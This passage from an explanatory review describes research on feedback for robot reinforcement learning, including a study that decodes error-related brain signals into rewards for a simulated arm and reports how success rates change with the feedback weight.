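The prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The question may also have encouraged it, because the robots always stopped before a collision and their distance was in that sense "sufficient". Better-timed prompts might therefore work as well as volunteered feedback. The researchers measured perceived safety only once per person, so they could tell who gave more approval but not whether each response was right. They did not train a robot on either set of responses.

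### Judgements decoded from brain signals

People could give feedback through brain recordings, without pressing anything. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used a response that appears in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices an error. A neural network estimates the probability, p, that the person has noticed an error. The agent's reward combines the task's own reward with 1 − p multiplied by a weight.

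The recordings came from 12 people in an earlier experiment with a different robot. The researchers replayed them while a simulated arm learned to move a can past obstacles, so the study tested realistic decoding errors rather than live human judgement. The network was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people. Late in training, agents with brain feedback succeeded in 39% of attempts. Agents with a detailed hand-made reward succeeded in 54%, and agents that received only rewards for success and penalties for collisions never succeeded. Even noisy feedback was evidently much better than almost no guidance, though results varied widely.

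Progress was slow with the default weight of 0.1, moderately better with 0.4 and best with 0.7. Kim and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the task and the decoder's accuracy. They suggest starting with a low weight and raising it during training, whereas DQN-TAMER lowers its weight. A policy-label algorithm could instead use the decoder's measured accuracy as a starting estimate of C, but Kim and colleagues did not try this. That estimate would account for decoding errors but not for mistakes the person watching makes about the robot.
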